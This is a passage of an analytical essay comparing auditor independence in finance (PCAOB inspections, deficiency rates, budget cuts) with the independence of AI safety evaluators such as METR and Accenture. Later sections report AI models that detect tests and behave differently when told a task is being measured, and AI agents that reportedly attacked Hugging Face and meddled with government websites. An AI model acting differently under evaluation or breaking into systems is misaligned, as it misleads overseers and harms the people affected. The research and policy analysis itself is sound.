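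Auditors may have issued the extra warnings to protect themselves, as rating agencies seem to have done after Dodd-Frank, but the drop in earnings management is harder to explain that way. Countries that shut out foreign inspectors may also differ in other ways, but two studies with different methods and weaknesses both found that inspection helped. No other part of the Act has comparable support. The broader choice between self-regulation and public inspection was still controversial, however, when Löhlein (2016) reviewed the research on both in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*.

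### What a deficiency means

The PCAOB's best-known statistic is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that inspectors judged the auditor to have signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor accepts a client's inventory list without testing it, even if every item is in the warehouse.

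The rate isn't an estimate for all audits either, because inspectors choose most files for their apparent risk and only some at random (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, similarly argues in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings were never meant as a full assessment of a firm.

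In 2025 inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates:

| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms inspected every year, outside the global networks | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
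| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the American stock market, so the fall in their deficiency rate from 20 to 8 per cent attracted the most attention. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 and then 5 per cent. Ho and Flook quote the firm attributing this to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

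George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that the Big Four's audits improved as much as their latest inspection results indicate. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he put the odds that chance explains EY's latest improvement at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four together at 1 in 14,000. If earlier trends had continued, the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. He suspects that the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed.

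The evidence for this is circumstantial, and Kramer concedes that the theory builds one speculation on another. In 2025 the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day, but in 2026 it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Firms have 30 days to dispute a draft, and successful challenges might explain the gaps, but the law keeps these exchanges confidential. The PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all came from EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of any decision about the firm's report.

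The Big Four's rate was only 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and then rose to 26 per cent by 2022. Compared with 2020, 8 per cent is low but not astonishing, and the earlier rise needs explaining as much as the fall. American firms outside the global networks also improved sharply, although they have much less political influence than the Big Four. This is evidence against special favours for the largest firms, but inspectors may still have become easier on everyone or chosen safer files.

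The trend abroad has gone the other way. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found an increase in problems since 2022. The PCAOB's own rate for foreign members of the global networks also rose slightly. American firms may indeed have invested more, but the PCAOB's chair said in October 2026 that staff were still working out what had produced the results.

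A deficiency rate depends on both the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspector, and outsiders can't separate the two. The researchers in Gujarat could send someone to measure the same chimney again, but nobody outside the PCAOB can repeat its inspections, because it doesn't reveal which audits it examined.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation and not a government agency, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Demetrios Logothetis became chair in February 2026.

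The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the PCAOB, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the fee on companies and brokers by 18.4 per cent to $306 million, CFO Dive reports. The chair's salary fell by 52 per cent and other members' by 42 per cent. In November the board approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needed the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about an eighth less than the 2025 budget.

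Enforcement fell more abruptly. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 actions over audits completed in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards. More than 98 per cent of that year's $17.6 million in penalties were imposed under Williams. Some cases may have been ready to settle before the change, which would exaggerate the drop, but the new policy also suggests there will be fewer cases. A board member's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* says enforcement will focus on significant violations that endanger investors, and inspections will focus more on firms' quality-control systems.

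At the same time, the PCAOB has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including separate ones for the global networks and for other firms (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

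The PCAOB's legal powers are otherwise intact. It can still register auditors, write their standards, inspect them and punish them, and it must still by law publish a report on every inspection of a firm that audits listed companies. But its spending has changed, and so has how often it imposes penalties. The compulsory fee prevents audit firms and their clients from withholding its funding, but doesn't protect it from the officials who set the fee.

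### Separating one reform from another

Inspection is the only part of the 2002 reforms with good evidence of a benefit, and that evidence exists partly by luck. The PCAOB didn't have enough staff to inspect every firm at once, and some foreign governments kept it out, so researchers could compare inspected and uninspected auditors. Congress applied the ban on consulting, the cooling-off rule and the hiring of auditors by audit committees to almost every listed company within a short period, after Andersen's collapse had frightened every other audit firm. If audits improved in 2004, any of these could have been the cause.

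The other reforms may therefore have worked even though the evidence for them is weak. A one-year cooling-off period might prevent a few serious cases that don't show up in an average. The ban on consulting might have stopped a problem that was still growing, even though Kinney and colleagues found no sign of it in the services they could test. Direct studies of partner rotation have found encouraging results in China and weak ones in the United States. The costs of firm rotation have been measured, but its benefits are uncertain.

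No large economy has switched its listed companies to auditors chosen and paid by someone else. Audit data can therefore show how well remedies work while companies pay their own auditors, but not what would happen if they stopped.

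## How AI evaluators are paid, chosen and allowed to publish

Companies that build advanced AI choose their own outside evaluators, much as other companies choose their auditors, but they don't always pay the evaluators. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, takes no money from the developers it assesses, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models or internal records. Developers have also kept varying amounts of control over what METR may publish.

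The best-documented terms date from 2026 and concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.

| Evaluator and task | Who pays | Who chooses | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, published October 2026 | METR, from donations | Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
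| METR, study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, August to October 2026 | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Private risk report, internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR, team embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | METR, from donations | Anthropic | Close to an employee's, for six people | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto |
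| Accenture, embedded at Anthropic, announced September 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Not settled when announced |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | METR accepts no fee | OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Claude models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

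Anthropic, the company being assessed, will fund the evaluation directly. In the same announcement, it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

The $1 billion is an expected investment, not a fee, so we can't tell from it how much Accenture will earn. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's 2025 revenue of roughly $70 billion. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm with that much other business has little to gain from protecting one client. But the people who deal with a client can have more at stake than the firm does, as at Andersen. Anthropic could be Faculty's most important client even if it is a small one for Accenture.

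Accenture's own investment could also give Anthropic some power over Accenture. Simunic and Stein explained that an auditor who spends heavily to learn a client's business loses that money if the client leaves. Similarly, Anthropic could make much of Accenture's investment worthless by ending the arrangement, unless other developers hire Faculty and Accenture can use its new capacity for them.

The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that they would form a business group around Claude, that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on it, and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By September 2026, according to Stanciuc, no customer had a larger Claude Code deployment than Accenture.

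In the audit scandals, the auditor sold other services to the company it audited. Accenture is mainly a customer of Anthropic, and it also makes money by helping other businesses use Claude. Anthropic wouldn't want to lose such a large customer, which gives Accenture some leverage that an auditor lacks. But a report that Claude was dangerous could hurt Accenture's sales of Claude projects, even if Anthropic took the criticism well. Paying Accenture from a pooled fund would not remove that conflict of interest.

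A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for choosing evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but operational dependence is harder to rule out because so many of its programmers use Claude Code.

Accenture was formerly Andersen Consulting, which billed Waste Management while its sister firm, Arthur Andersen, audited the company. It separated from Andersen in 2000, took its present name the next year, and had no part in the Enron audits. Critics will probably mention the connection, but it is a coincidence and isn't evidence about Accenture's work on AI.

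### Evaluators who take no fee

METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units by which developers charge for running their models, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

Refusing a fee removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but the developer can still withdraw access. A rating agency usually gains its next fee from a favourable finding, while METR would gain its next invitation, without which it would have much less to report.

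Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor after an unwelcome report. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Gyges concludes, partly for these reasons, that METR is not a meaningful check.

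Expelling METR would do some harm to Anthropic's reputation, because Anthropic has publicly promised outside evaluation. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But concern for its reputation was supposed to restrain Andersen too, and a developer could replace METR with a more agreeable evaluator and still keep the promise.

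Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and talking to several more, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several evaluators should find more than a single evaluator would, provided the public sees all their reports. A developer that can withhold reports can shop for favorable findings even if every evaluator is honest, so publication rules matter even for evaluators who take no money.

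### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the private talks.

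Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for the developer's own staff to watch the evaluators at work, but this might make employees less willing to speak frankly to the evaluators. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. OpenAI later made an agreement with METR, so the two developers did not end up barring a whole organisation from working at both, though they could still keep the individual teams apart.

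Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from newer firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

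Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with the terms of a METR review published a week later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did not use that right. METR made minor changes to the wording and method after Anthropic's comments, but kept all its conclusions.

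METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that under these terms, Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of METR's embedded team. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. The six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

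Trade secrets are a problem here, and one of Reuters' sources pointed out that they can overlap with the evidence on risk. For example, the amount of computing power a developer uses in training would interest its competitors, but it would also help an outsider judge how quickly the developer's models are likely to improve. A rule that lets the developer remove every trade secret could therefore remove much of the evidence for an evaluator's conclusion.

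### A critical finding with most of the evidence removed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. For its study of Anthropic's research, METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain that the factor was below 2. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

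METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

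On 5 November METR published that estimate with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator could easily have avoided saying so, because the evidence was uncertain and Anthropic had already published a more reassuring view.

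However, readers could not check most of the reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The terms let METR reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This safeguard is useful because readers can see how much they are taking on trust, but it doesn't help them decide whether that trust is justified.

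Investors don't normally see an auditor's working papers, but audit opinions follow published standards, and PCAOB inspectors can read the files behind them. AI evaluation has no settled standards, and nobody routinely inspects the evaluators' work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, therefore argues that plans to "verify" and "audit" safety claims come too early. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A developer can report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can work out better standards.

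Anthropic defends redaction by saying that some of the evidence could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of misuse justifies withholding evidence even from well-meaning readers, but commercial secrecy mainly protects the company. If a redaction doesn't show which reason applies, the public has to accept both. Griffin and Tang could show that a rating agency had gone beyond its own model's results only because they obtained those results. Nobody could make the same check on an evaluator whose key figures are missing.

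These records show that evaluators are exposed to pressure. None shows an evaluator changing a conclusion to suit a developer, and METR's November reports are evidence that this did not happen in one case. But the evidence from finance came largely from subpoenaed emails and private files, and investigators have obtained nothing similar from AI evaluators. A developer's comments on a draft are usually private, so the public would probably not know if an evaluator had softened a finding in response.

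### Scope and time

OpenAI set out its terms for four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The limit on scope may matter as much as the redactions. An evaluator can publish its full report on a model's hacking skills without telling the public how the company protects the model from theft. McKesson & Robbins's auditor cited an agreed scope to explain why it had never checked the warehouses. A small team can't examine everything, so readers need to know what it left out and who made that choice.

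Delay is also more serious for AI than for company accounts. An audit covers a year that has already ended, but a model may be in use, or its successor in training, before an evaluator reports. METR published its view of Anthropic's models of 15 July sixteen weeks later, too late to affect decisions made that summer.

Evaluators have also had little time to test models before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation can speed up existing tests, but people still need time to notice problems that nobody has written a test for.

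Embedding evaluators should help, because they are already inside the company when training begins, but it will not by itself make their results repeatable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The Gujarat researchers caught auditors who reported false readings by repeating the measurements. An outsider would struggle to repeat METR's latest results without the same access to Anthropic.

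### Donors, colleagues and friends

An evaluator that takes no fee needs another source of money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

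Page Hedley, for example, runs Guidelight, one of the evaluators Bak-Coleman discusses. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and has long funded research on the dangers of AI. The evaluators are also connected with one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

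Suppose a donor's foundation holds $1 billion of shares in an AI developer and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. A damaging report that cut the share price by 5 per cent would cost the foundation $50 million, or five years of the evaluator's funding. Giving the shares to the foundation prevents the donor from profiting personally, but the foundation still has less to spend if the developer does badly. Any effect on the evaluation depends on whether anyone at the foundation cares more about the shares than about safety, and whether the evaluator knows it.

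Bak-Coleman's argument is about appearance and includes no claim that a donor influenced a report. It uses METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that checked the companies' environmental safety. The comparison is fair as a test of appearance but less useful for judging actual bias, because many donors to AI safety gave out of fear of what the companies might build.

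Personal ties raise similar doubts. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR also hired someone directly from Anthropic.

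METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges credits METR with candour but argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well placed to evaluate its models. They are probably right about the expertise. Audit firms have the same problem, but they have many more accountants to choose from.

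Evidence from finance suggests considering where evaluators expect to work next as well as where they have worked before. Rating analysts favoured companies they later joined, while studies of companies that hired their former auditors found mixed results. Hiring former Anthropic employees gives METR inside knowledge but may also bring divided loyalties. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic has a more direct reason to please it than one who used to work there.

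### Too close to the companies, or too afraid of AI

Friendship with developers would tend to make evaluators too lenient, but some critics worry that evaluators will be too harsh. Curi reports that critics have singled out some of them, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. These critics suspect that people committed to the idea that AI could be catastrophic will find danger where others would not.

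The two biases would not necessarily cancel out. An evaluator might exaggerate the long-term danger of AI and still judge a particular company's handling of that danger too generously, especially if it considers the company more responsible than its rivals. METR's November review doesn't fit either accusation well. In it, METR agreed that the immediate risk was low, which an alarmist would have been reluctant to do, and questioned Anthropic's more reassuring account of its warning threshold.

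Some officials and AI executives would prefer evaluators from outside this community. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many evaluations focus on performance and neglect issues such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Such a contractor may have fewer friends at the AI companies, but it has its own commercial clients.

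Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Competitors would have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other, but they might exaggerate a rival's faults or learn its secrets. They might also go easy on one another, hoping for the same treatment. Peer review among audit firms showed the same weakness when Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report.

### Government testers

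A government evaluator doesn't need a developer's fee or a donor's grant. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is an independent division of the Commerce Department. But companies take part in the current federal process voluntarily, so a publicly funded evaluator still has to keep them willing to participate.

It also exposes testers to political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, revealed that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story described this as a concern for the centre's independence, but it does not show that anyone changed a test result.

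Some contact with the White House is normal for a federal agency, and an urgent discovery about a dangerous model should reach senior officials quickly. But an informal reporting line is more worrying than a formal one because outsiders can't easily tell which requests came through it. The White House could press for leniency if it wants American companies to look safe, or for harsher treatment of a company it is in a dispute with. The SEC cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its board even though the PCAOB is funded by compulsory fees, and a testing centre inside a government department has even less protection from a change of political priorities.

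## Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Experience in finance suggests that assessors tend to favour whoever hires them, and that fear for their reputation restrains them only if outsiders are likely to notice the bias. AI evaluation differs from rating and auditing in several ways, some of which make these lessons less useful and others more worrying.

### Few failures to learn from

When a bond defaults or a company restates its accounts, anyone can look up who rated the bond or audited the accounts. Moody's gave its top rating to more than 9,000 mortgage securities in 2006 alone, so its bad method eventually produced many visible failures. AI evaluators are often asked about disasters that have never happened, so there are no past failures to check those judgments against.

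Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. If 50 such models are each used for a year, the chance of no catastrophe is 61 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the estimate were right. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator is accurate. Among 5,000 bonds, a default rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 5 defaults and a rate of 1 in 100 about 50, so investors could easily tell the two rates apart.

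The incidents of 2026 provide part of a record. OpenAI said in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and in September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's systems had also meddled with US government websites. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists these among a series of breaches by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

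Evaluators can learn from such incidents what their tests ought to detect. But an incident counts for or against an evaluator only if that evaluator had published a finding about the same model and kind of behaviour. A report on how many hacking exercises a model can complete doesn't predict how often its agents will break into websites. Also, OpenAI itself disclosed the July attack, so a count of incidents partly measures how candid each developer is.

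The shortage of feedback strengthens the lesson from finance, because an evaluator's reputation is a weak safeguard if nobody can tell good evaluators from bad ones. The best reply is that we can judge evaluators by how well they predict small failures instead of large ones. For example, they could forecast how often a model will work around a restriction over the next three months, and those forecasts could be checked much sooner than the rating of a thirty-year bond.

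That would help expose careless evaluators, but an evaluator who forecasts small failures well could still miss a large one. Buck Shlegeris, in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, expects the risks from AI to look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. Rating agencies had a similar problem when years of rising house prices made their mortgage models look sound.

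### Honest evaluators can be wrong

Auditors test accounts against agreed accounting rules. AI evaluators usually work out the criteria with each client, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps clients define what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time".

Because AI evaluation lacks standards, a client who helps write the test can make it easier without asking anyone to falsify a result, which gives clients more influence than they have in auditing. The lack of standards also means that an evaluator under no pressure may choose a test that fails to measure the danger, and changing who pays would not correct that mistake.

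Even a well-chosen test has limits. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 times to help with something dangerous and it never succeeds. The evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1.5 per cent. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, a million such requests from users would produce 15,000 successes. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator tried as hard as a determined criminal would, and that the test resembled real use.

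Evaluations can also go wrong for more mundane reasons. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model when their computers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. Some faults in the software that connects evaluators to a model appear only after hours of testing. An evaluator could honestly mistake the resulting poor performance for a sign that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

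The finance lesson about conflicts of interest is mostly irrelevant to errors like these. It still matters indirectly, because immature methods make honest evaluators disagree more, and Skreta and Veldkamp showed that disagreement makes shopping for ratings profitable. Better methods would therefore reduce bias as well as error.

One reply is that agreed rules protect the public less than they seem to. The 3 per cent rule that Enron exploited was weak, and Brundage and colleagues warn that fixed criteria can turn an audit into box-ticking. Companies also bought audits before American law required them, when the rules were much less developed. Immature standards are therefore a poor reason to postpone AI evaluation, though they do make a simple pass less trustworthy.

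Other industries may be better guides than finance here. Kalkar and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators compare computer models of reactors with experimental results, and that drug regulators ask for data showing that a laboratory method suits its purpose. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to be able to report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information.

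### Models that change or detect the test

Leading AI developers release a new model about every two months on average, by Kalkar and colleagues' count. The developers also adjust models and the software around them between releases. Brundage and colleagues think this can make an evaluation misleading within days or weeks.

Credit ratings also went out of date. When Moody's and S&P tightened their mortgage models in 2006, they left most existing ratings unchanged. AI evaluations differ mainly in that they go out of date faster, which strengthens the case for checking an assessor's work continuously instead of once a year.

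Finance has no close equivalent of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, a model would pick out the test between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

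The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when tested. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. But correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the scores substantially in opposite directions.

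*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern from a small experiment on Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task, but in only 7 per cent after the experimenter added a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

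A test result is hard to correct for an effect of unknown size. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

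When a company deceives its auditors, as the managers of McKesson & Robbins did, somebody at the company knows the truth, and a court can punish them. But an AI developer may be as badly misled by a test as the outside evaluator is, and paying the evaluator from a neutral fund wouldn't help in that case.

Independence does matter once an evaluator notices the problem. An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill may be tempted to publish a favourable finding with a caveat. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that instead declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. EY belatedly did something similar when it refused to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts.

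### Evaluators that use the same models

Professional codes treat independence as a matter of people and money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that this is too narrow when evaluators use AI. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the system under test may miss the same faults, even if its owner is honest. METR, for example, used Anthropic's models to analyse data about Anthropic.

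If *n* reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, together they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families of models provided roughly two independent votes.

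This weakens the case for simply adding more assessors. Rating agencies that shared an assumption about house prices had the same weakness, but their analysts could have questioned the assumption without changing their tools. An evaluator can reply that people will repeat the most important checks, or that it will use another developer's model. Using another developer's model offers limited reassurance, since those nine judges already came from seven different families.

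### Access matters more than fees

Changing who pays evaluators would do little to make METR more independent, because it takes no fee from developers but depends on them for access. Brundage and colleagues note that this kind of dependence may discourage evaluators from publishing something damaging.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) extends the point to the computers and data that evaluators use. It examines 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa. Where researchers designed the tests but didn't control the resources needed to run them, the projects never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests. It is still a useful warning about free computing credits, which a developer can withdraw as easily as a fee.

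This problem is milder in finance, because a rating agency that loses an issuer's confidence can still use the audited accounts that listed companies must publish. An AI evaluator that loses access to an unreleased model has no comparable public records to use.

An evaluator could assume the worst about anything a company doesn't disclose. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, at first gave Google a poor score for security because the company had disclosed so little. According to Buck Shlegeris, some staff at Google DeepMind then considered the project less credible. But if an evaluator makes its best guess instead, a company can get a better score by hiding bad news.

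The lesson about fees therefore applies only partly to evaluators like METR, while the PCAOB's experience becomes more relevant, because its inspectors don't need an audit firm's permission to read the firm's files. The best reply is that some useful work needs no special access. Shlegeris says that his organisation, Redwood, doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but by then it is too late to advise on whether to release it.

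### A handful of developers

Audit firms have thousands of clients, and DeAngelo argued that the risk of losing the others keeps an auditor honest with any one of them. An evaluator that depends on five equally valuable developers has a much weaker incentive. If it helps one developer hide a problem, it keeps that developer's fifth of its business but risks the other four-fifths, so the chance of exposure must be above 25 per cent to deter it. For a firm with 100 equal clients, the threshold is about 1 per cent.

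The small number of AI developers strengthens the lesson from finance. It also makes an evaluator of advanced AI more like the mortgage desk at a rating agency, which depended on a few banks, than like an ordinary auditor.

Evaluators could look for other customers. Hospitals, insurers and other companies that use AI also want independent tests, and Fathom puts business spending on AI at $37 billion in 2025. An evaluator with many such customers would have more to lose from a dishonest finding. But much of the AI those customers use is built on a few developers' models, so the evaluator might still need the same developers' cooperation.

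Evaluators also have some bargaining power. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate advanced AI, so a developer that has promised outside evaluation can't easily replace a respected team. And a few developers are easier to supervise than thousands of listed companies.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of auditing and found that public bodies tended to do more of the work in risky industries with few companies, such as nuclear power. It did not measure whether the systems with more public involvement worked better, but the comparison is still a reason to doubt that a private market like the one for company audits is the natural model for AI.

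### When the law rewards a good rating

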